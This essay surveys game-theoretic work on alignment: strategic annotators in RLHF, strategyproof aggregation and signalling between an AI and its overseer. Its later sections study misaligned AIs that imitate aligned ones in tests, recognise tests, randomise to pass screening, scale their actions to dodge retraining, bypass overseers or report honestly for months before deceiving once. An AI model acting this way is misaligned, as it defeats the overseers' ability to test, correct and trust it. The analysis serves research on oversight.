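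With rewards up to 10, this guarantee requires the humans' own work to count for more than ten times as much as the robot's, so the robot adds little. But the bound covers every possible rule, and a particular rule may need a much smaller β. Each step of exaggeration by the third employee moves the average by only a third of a step, so if her loss is proportional to the distance from her ideal, any β above 1/3 keeps her honest. In a simple vote among three people with three options, Fickinger and colleagues found that a third of all possible preferences gave a voter a reason to be strategic when β was 0, and a ninth did when β was 1. In their simulated grid world, however, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β exceeded about 100.

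Even honest demonstrations may not tell the robot enough. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each demonstrates her favourite, which has a total value of 0.6 across both people. Nobody demonstrates the middle option, which has a total of 0.8. In another method, the robot works with each person in turn and lets her keep the reward only for actions she hasn't chosen before, so she starts with her favourite and moves on to her next favourite each time. The best possible total is then at most about √(m log m) times the method's average total, where m is the number of actions. For 100 actions, ignoring constants, that is a factor of 21.

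### Strategic annotators

Developers of language models usually learn preferences by pooling the judgements of annotators who compare pairs of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that this pooling in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. This rule rewards annotators who misreport their preferences.

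For example, suppose five annotators each compare every pair of three answers. Three of them rank A above B above C, and two rank B above A above C. Answer A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If the two who prefer B pretend to like A least, A wins only six and B has the most wins, although most annotators prefer A.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences can also be manipulated. In the paper's model, an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The numbers below come from one of the paper's examples, with names added for the features.

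| Answer | Brevity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose answer A scores 0.5 on both brevity and politeness, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness, each with a weight of 1. An AI that maximises the total picks A, for 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike politeness, with a weight of −1, A seems to be worth nothing to her. The reported totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the AI picks B. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. In a more extreme example, one annotator reduces the group's total almost to zero by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

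Making the method strategyproof can also reduce the total it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method for k annotators has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. For example, a dictatorship with ten annotators might give one her favourite when the other nine hate it. The result does not imply that a strategyproof method does this badly on ordinary data, where people agree about much more.

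### What a median of annotators costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues improve on this by extending the median to many features. Their method uses each annotator's comparisons to estimate her weights, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

This assumes that the AI can raise or lower each feature independently of the others, so that each feature becomes a separate question with its own median. Brevity and politeness may not be independent, since a polite answer often takes more words.

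Annotators still have a small incentive to misreport their weights because the AI has to estimate them from noisy comparisons. If it could read the weights directly, nobody would gain by misreporting them. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the maximum gain. This maximum also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the AI might do, including behaviour that only an annotator who misreports would ask for.

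The loss in accuracy, compared with the best behaviour for the group, is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the best behaviour. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from estimating the weights. With 10 features, 100 annotators and 1,000 comparisons each, the terms are 0.3 and 10. Each annotator would have to make a million comparisons to bring the second term down to the size of the first. This is an upper bound, so the real loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee is of little use for datasets of realistic size.

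The first term also depends on the proof's assumption that the median approaches the mean as the group grows. This is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. Suppose six people in ten give politeness a weight of −1, and four in ten give it a weight of 3. The mean weight is 0.6, so the AI should be as polite as possible. But the median is −1, so the AI will be as rude as possible, however many annotators it has.

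In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) have people vote on each decision the AI will face, which avoids the need to adjust features independently. They set aside the problem of estimating preferences and again assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. Each decision is between two answers, and a person's welfare is the average of what she gets over all decisions. She can't gain by voting for the answer she likes less, and she can't exaggerate because a vote doesn't record how strongly she prefers an answer.

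For the same reason, the AI cannot take into account how much people care. Two people who would each gain 0.1 from an answer can outvote one who would lose 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, in which the AI picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. This is also strategyproof, and it gives everyone some influence on average. For the three employees, however, the expected sum of squared losses would be 0.49, twice that under honest averaging.

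### Proposals that serve the provider

A conflict of interest can also affect which options the AI presents. The three selection rules of Benavoli and colleagues can be compared by the scores they give a proposal. With δ for its expected advantage, τ for the AI's uncertainty about that advantage and s² = τ² + 2σ², as in the deferral formula, the scores are

- natural (most improvement): δΦ(δ/τ) + τφ(δ/τ),
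- corporate (most likely to be accepted): Φ(δ/s),
- collaborative (best that the overseer can recognise): δΦ(δ/s) + (τ²/s)φ(δ/s).

The natural and collaborative scores differ only because the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose σ is 1 and the AI has two candidate proposals. The safe one is certain to be better than the status quo by 1. The bold one is equally likely to be better or worse than the status quo, with a τ of 2.4.

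| Rule | Safe proposal | Bold proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Corporate | 76% | 50% |
| Collaborative | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The collaborative rule favours the bold proposal because the overseer would reject the safe one by mistake 24 per cent of the time. With the bold proposal the difference is usually large, in one direction or the other, and she rarely misjudges a large difference. But this score assumes that the AI will defer. If it could act on its own, it would do better to carry out the safe proposal and get the full 1, so it should choose its proposal and decide whether to defer in a single step.

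The overseer's mistakes can make the corporate rule work better for her. If she never errs and the AI knows her utilities, any improvement satisfies the rule, however small. If she has choice noise with a σ of 1, she accepts an improvement of 0.1 in 53 per cent of cases and an improvement of 3 in 98 per cent, so the AI proposes the larger one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that all three rules select the best option when the AI is certain of her utilities and her choices are noisy. They call the natural and corporate rules "ideally the best ones", but by their own result the natural and collaborative rules find the best option whether or not she makes mistakes.

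An overseer who faces the corporate rule may have a reason to misreport. Suppose she makes no errors, and the AI can offer her an improvement of 0.1 or one of 3. Its provider earns money from each proposal she accepts, so the AI offers the small improvement first and saves the large one for later. If she falsely reports that she prefers the status quo to the small improvement, the AI will expect her to accept only the large one and will offer it immediately. The claim that she has no incentive to deceive the AI depends on the AI maximising her payoff, but this AI maximises the number of proposals she accepts.

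### Do people really do this?

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what a system learns about them. They recruited 750 people online to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each person listened in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs.

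The researchers told a random half of the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the other half that it was learning what people in general like. Before the second session, they told a random third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The remaining third was told neither. The player actually picked every song in these sessions at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

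People who thought likes and dislikes counted most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time did. (The paper gives this gap as 80 per cent in one place and a factor of 1.9 in another. The averages give 83 per cent.) Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. Effects on the variation in listening time between songs were weaker, and the information about the algorithm had no statistically significant effect on this variation.

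Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group used likes and dislikes less than the uninformed group did, although its instructions didn't mention these buttons. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that no instructions mentioned. However, information about the algorithm should matter most to people who will receive its recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign that it did. Some participants may have been following the instructions or habits from other music services.

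In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they try to steer the algorithms they use in daily life. Some ignore songs they like because they don't want too many similar ones, and others keep separate accounts for different moods.

The experiment shows that people's feedback depends on how they think a system will use it. It doesn't show that the feedback was false, because the researchers did not know which songs people really liked. People may have pressed "like" more often to make their true preferences clearer. These listeners also wanted the system to understand them, so they were more like the teaching overseers in an assistance game than the employee who reports 1 instead of 0.9.

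Paid annotators have different incentives, because each is one of many and most will not receive personal recommendations from the model they help to train. In this they resemble the participants who thought they were teaching the system about people in general, and who gave less feedback. An annotator may still want to influence the model, for instance on a political question, or may give whichever answers earn the most money for the least effort. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models workers with both motives, and defines a method as truthful if honest answers earn them more influence or payment over the whole job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that can reward sincere answers even when nobody can check them.

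No such scheme helps if the annotator has no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Such inconsistency could come from carelessness, confusion or strategy, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. To find out more, researchers could adapt the music experiment by telling annotators different things about how training will use their answers and checking whether the answers change.

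## When the AI also has a private type

In the music experiment, people changed their behaviour when they thought a system was learning from it. An AI may do the same when its overseer is deciding whether to trust it. The AI is then the sender, and its type is either its goals or something it has learned but she hasn't. She is the receiver and has to infer the type from what the AI says and does.

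Suppose the shop tests a new assistant before letting it handle complaints alone. The overseer thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it shares her aims and a 0.1 probability that it is misaligned, meaning it would refuse valid refunds if nobody were checking. An assistant that shares her aims passes every test. If a misaligned one imitates it perfectly, both types are equally likely to produce a clean record, so her belief stays at 0.9 however many tests she runs.

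Imitation may be imperfect, however. If a misaligned assistant gives itself away in 20 per cent of tests, independently each time, it passes five in a row with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Five clean tests then raise her belief to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.33) = 0.965,

and twenty raise it to 0.999. One failure would prove misalignment, but only because the other type never fails in this example. If an assistant that shares her aims also fails 5 per cent of tests, five clean tests raise her belief to 0.955, and a failure on the first test lowers it to 0.69. To measure how often misaligned assistants give themselves away, she would have to test some that she already knew to be misaligned.

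### What imitation has to cost

As with education in Spence's model, a signal separates the types if the unwanted type would lose more than it gains by imitating it, while the wanted type still gains by sending it. Suppose deployment is worth 4 to either type of assistant, and each can do extra work to prove itself. Each unit of work lowers the payoff by 0.5 for the assistant that shares the overseer's aims and by 1 for the misaligned one. At four units, the misaligned assistant would lose as much as it gains from deployment, so requiring slightly more than four units separates the types. The assistant that shares the overseer's aims then gives up about 2 to gain 4.

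*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) studies what happens when senders can use AI to produce their signals. In its model, the low type may adopt AI while the high type, which saves less by using it, keeps working by hand. In the example above, halving the imitator's cost would give both types a cost of 0.5 per unit. Separation would then take eight units and cost the wanted type 4, which is all it stood to gain. Lowering the imitator's cost can therefore lead to pooling even though the wanted type's own costs haven't changed.

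It is hard to think of extra work that would burden only a misaligned AI. The obvious candidate is good behaviour, because a misaligned AI that does what the overseer wants gives up the chance to pursue its own goals. But this is a sacrifice only when the behaviour has consequences the AI cares about, so the AI loses nothing by behaving well when it knows it is being tested.

Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) was an early application of these ideas to companies that build AI. A beneficence signal is anything visible about a developer that suggests its technology is good for society, such as a statement of principles, a fairness score or an agreement to let outsiders audit it. Rosenstock assumes that a signal's content comes from how a whole community uses it, not from what the sender intends. If companies that ignore their ethical principles publish the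 same ones as companies that follow them, a regulator can learn nothing from the document about what a company will do, even if the people who wrote it were sincere.

Rosenstock therefore recommends signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that jumps high in front of a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch, and a slow gazelle can't jump as high. The bright colours of a poisonous frog are easier to fake, and some harmless frogs have them too. Placing a burden on senders can protect a signal that is easy to fake, provided that honest senders can bear it.

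A good signal, such as a test score, may become unreliable once regulators or customers reward it, because developers then have a reason to raise the score without improving what it measures. Small deceptions can also persist, since receivers keep using a signal that is still roughly right. Rosenstock mostly discusses developers, but expects the same reasoning to apply to AI systems as they become more independent. This reasoning doesn't require deciding whether the systems have intentions. The paper is conceptual and includes no equilibrium calculation, so it doesn't predict which signals would survive.

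### Tests the AI cannot tell from real work

If the AI gives up little by behaving well in tests it recognises, but more elsewhere, the overseer could try to make tests unrecognisable. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) analyse an AI that cannot remember earlier tests or tell a test from deployment. A developer could create these conditions by running identical copies of the AI or by resetting it after each test.

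In their model, the overseer gains G if the deployed AI behaves well and loses 1 if it behaves badly. A misaligned AI has the opposite preferences, losing 1 if it behaves well in deployment and gaining R if it behaves badly. Everyone gets 0 if she doesn't deploy it. Because the AI can't tell the situations apart, it has to behave well with the same probability p in all of them. If she deploys it only after N clean tests, its expected payoff is

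pᴺ × (R(1 − p) − p),

which is highest at p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

The AI randomises between behaving well and behaving badly. If it always behaved well, it would pass the tests but then have to behave well in deployment too, for a payoff of −1. If it always behaved badly, the overseer would never deploy it. With R = 1 and five tests, it behaves well 42 per cent of the time and passes all five tests with a probability of about 1.3 per cent. Five clean tests raise the overseer's belief from 0.9 to 0.999, compared with 0.965 for the assistant that revealed itself in one test in five.

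When a misaligned AI has more to gain from deployment, the overseer may want to deploy it. With R = 4 and G = 1, the AI is willing to behave well up to 80 per cent of the time, and the overseer benefits if it does so more than half the time. She could promise to deploy any AI that behaves well in just under 80 per cent of a very large number of tests. Her expected payoff would approach 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.96, which is more than the 0.9 she would get by identifying and rejecting every misaligned AI. This works only if the promise binds her. Chen and colleagues prove that if she is free to decide after the tests, she can't get more than 0.9 in equilibrium.

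An AI that remembers its tests is harder to screen. The overseer could draw the number of tests at random, so that the AI never knows whether the next task is real. This works only if she commits to deploying the AI after the number of tests drawn, even if that number is zero. Without that commitment, the AI can work out which task must be the last and behave well until then. Chen and colleagues prove that she then does no better by testing the AI than by deciding on her prior alone.

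Researchers have found that current language models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, so an overseer should update less on a clean record. If a misaligned assistant recognises half of its tests, passes all of those and gives itself away in 20 per cent of the rest, it passes 90 per cent overall. Five clean tests then raise the overseer's belief that the assistant is aligned from 0.9 to only 0.94. If a misaligned assistant would recognise every test, her belief stays at 0.9. Partial recognition is less of a problem in the model of Chen and colleagues. As long as anything the AI might notice in deployment could also turn up in a test, an overseer who insists on a perfect record can still screen out misaligned AIs almost perfectly, given enough tests. The theorem holds in the limit and doesn't give the number of tests needed.

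### An AI that expects retraining

A developer who finds that an AI is misaligned may retrain it instead of discarding it, which gives the AI another reason to hide its type. An informal model shows how this could work. The AI's type is a number t, the action it would most like to take, while its trainer would like the action to be 0. The AI acts once, and the trainer forms an estimate t̂ of its type and shifts the type down by t̂. The retrained AI then acts on its new type, t − t̂. If the original AI still cares about that second action, and gives it a weight of δ, it wants to minimise

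(a − t)² + δt̂²,

where a is its first action.

The AI would therefore like to seem closer to 0 than it is. Suppose AIs of every type scale their first action down to a = kt. A trainer who knows this can divide the action by k to recover t exactly. The scaling is a best reply to that trainer when k(1 − k) = δ. If δ is 3/16, for example, k can be 3/4. An AI that would like to do 1 then does 0.75 instead, and the trainer still correctly concludes that its type is 1. The AI has a reason to keep scaling, because a trainer who expects it would interpret an action of 1 as a type of 1.33 and retrain the AI too much.

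k(1 − k) is at most 1/4, so no such k exists when δ is greater than 1/4. In that case, if types can lie on either side of 0, some types near 0 must act alike, and the trainer can't tell them apart. An AI that cares enough about its future behaviour therefore conceals its type most effectively when its preferences differ only slightly from the trainer's.

The trainer could get more information by promising milder retraining. With δ = 1, a promise to correct only half of the estimated difference reduces the weight on the estimate to 1/4, and a k of 1/2 then reveals every type. But once the trainer knows the type, it does better by correcting the whole difference, so the promise works only if the AI believes the trainer will keep it. The model is only a sketch, which assumes that retraining can shift one number by a chosen amount and that an AI cares what its retrained successor does.

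### What waiting tells the overseer

An AI that shares the overseer's aims can still have a private type, because it may know facts that she doesn't. This is the case in the File Deletion Game from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where only she knows her operating system's version and only the AI knows whether the code suits version 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both players, and not running it is worth 0:

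| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0 she expects a loss of 1 and stops it, and on version 2.0 she expects a gain of 2 and lets it run. The expected payoff over all four combinations is 1. The players do better if the AI waits only when the code is modern and runs legacy code at once, bypassing her half the time. She can then infer from its waiting that the code is modern, and the expected payoff rises to 7/4.

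A single message would solve this problem. If the AI could tell the human which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an expected payoff of 2. If she told the AI her version instead, it could make every decision itself, for the same payoff. In the paper, Garber, Subramani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which it always defers to the human. If the human can communicate everything she has observed, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never defers.

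Between these extremes, more communication can make the AI defer less. Giving both players more messages never lowers the best payoff they can reach, but it can allow new strategies in which the AI waits less often. Garber and colleagues prove that one extra message for the AI can change its best behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. Limiting what the human can say may also make the AI wait less.

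Informing the human better can have the same effect. In a variant of the game, she has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code works on 2.0 and on only one of the older versions. If she sees only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the AI always to wait, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, always waiting gives 7/6, but running one kind of code without asking and waiting with the other gives 4/3. Her extra knowledge is most useful when she also knows which kind of code she is judging, and she can infer this when the AI waits with only one kind.

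These results are for the best pair of strategies, which requires the human to understand what the AI's waiting means. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the AI's waiting. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff, so an AI that serves her might prefer to keep her less informed. All of these results assume that the game lasts one round and that replying does not itself reduce the payoff.

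### A robot that has seen the damaged shelf

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a cost for asking and lets the game repeat. In the main example, a robot fetches items from high shelves in a warehouse. Its sensors show whether a shelf bracket is sound or damaged, which the human operator can't see from the floor. She knows how much she values speed and safety, which the robot doesn't know. Both types stay the same from round to round, and each round runs as follows:

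1. Both see the situation, and a fixed policy proposes an action.
2. The robot either goes ahead or asks. At the same time, the operator decides whether she will trust the robot or oversee it if it asks.
3. If the robot asked and she chose to oversee, she can stop the action for that round.
4. Both see what happened and update their beliefs.

Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and overseeing does not change it. To an operator who cares about safety, a fast retrieval is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks it is damaged with probability 0.3, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought the probability of damage was above 430/1,270, or about 0.34.

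If she learns nothing from being asked, the robot has no reason to ask, because it would lose 100 and she would approve the retrieval anyway. So it goes ahead with the retrieval even when the shelf is damaged, although it knows about the damage and shares her aims. As in the pooling equilibrium of the small game, neither has a reason to change strategy, because her belief would stay at 0.3 after an unexpected question.

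If both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged, one question is enough for her to stop the retrieval. The robot still has to consider whether she cares about safety, since another type of operator would want the retrieval even from a damaged shelf. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that she does is above 100/840, or about 0.12. In the example it is 0.5, and the average gain from asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round. Her prior probability of damage affects the size of this gain, but not whether the robot should ask.

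Repeated rounds can correct an operator who ignores the robot's questions, for example through accidents. If the bracket is damaged, the robot drops the item or topples the stack in 90 per cent of retrievals. Neither happens if the bracket is sound, so the first accident reveals the damage. For weaker evidence, Tong proves upper and lower bounds on the average number of rounds it takes to change the operator's decision. For instance, if an alarm went off in 20 per cent of retrievals from a damaged shelf and 10 per cent of those from a sound one, the operator would need between 4 and 20 rounds on average for her belief to move from 0.3 to above 0.34. The robot would learn nothing about her during those rounds, because it learns her type only from how she responds when it asks.

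The robot can also ask even when it knows the operator will approve this time. In this part of the model she takes the question into account one round late, so the first retrieval goes ahead and she stops the later ones. If each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, this plan is better than never asking, provided the probability that she cares about safety is above 0.13 (0.12/0.9). Tong doesn't compare it with waiting for accidents. The plan is wasteful because the robot asks every round for ever, even after the operator has shown that she doesn't mind.

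Asking may look better than it is because the robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could also abandon the retrieval, it would get 0 and avoid the 100 it loses by asking. Asking is better than abandoning only if the other type of operator values a retrieval from a damaged shelf at more than 200, because the operator is that type with probability 0.5. The exact thresholds also depend on each side having two types, independent of the other side's, and on the operator being able only to approve or stop. Tong leaves the best plan over many rounds as an open problem.

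### When the overseer doubts the AI's aims as well

The File Deletion Game and the warehouse game both assume that the AI shares the human's aims. An overseer who isn't sure of this has to judge both the AI's aims and its information from the same behaviour. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.9 that the assistant is aligned and plays the File Deletion Game well, and 0.1 that it is misaligned and always runs the code without asking. The aligned assistant also runs the code without asking half the time, so seeing this lowers her belief that the assistant is aligned only to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Her belief falls so little because an aligned assistant sometimes has a legitimate reason to bypass her, which makes a misaligned one harder to recognise.

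Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, study senders whose aims the receiver knows. A sender reveals everything if its aims match the receiver's and nothing if they are completely opposed. The overseer, however, doesn't know which kind of sender she has. Suppose the warehouse robot is opposed to the operator with probability 0.1. Unlike a helpful robot, an opposed one would ask when the bracket is sound and go ahead when it is damaged. If the robot asks, the bracket is therefore damaged with probability 0.27/0.34, or 0.79, which is well above the 0.34 at which she should stop the retrieval. She should keep acting on the robot's questions unless she thinks it is at least about 46 per cent likely to be opposed.

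*Friend or Foe* (2025) also assumes that an AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, and it models a single decision about which patients to treat. It leaves partial alignment and repeated interaction for later work. Both would matter in the warehouse. An opposed robot that reversed every signal would soon expose itself, because stacks would topple when it hadn't asked. If it cared about the long run, it could instead report damaged brackets honestly for months and stay silent about the one that mattered most to it.
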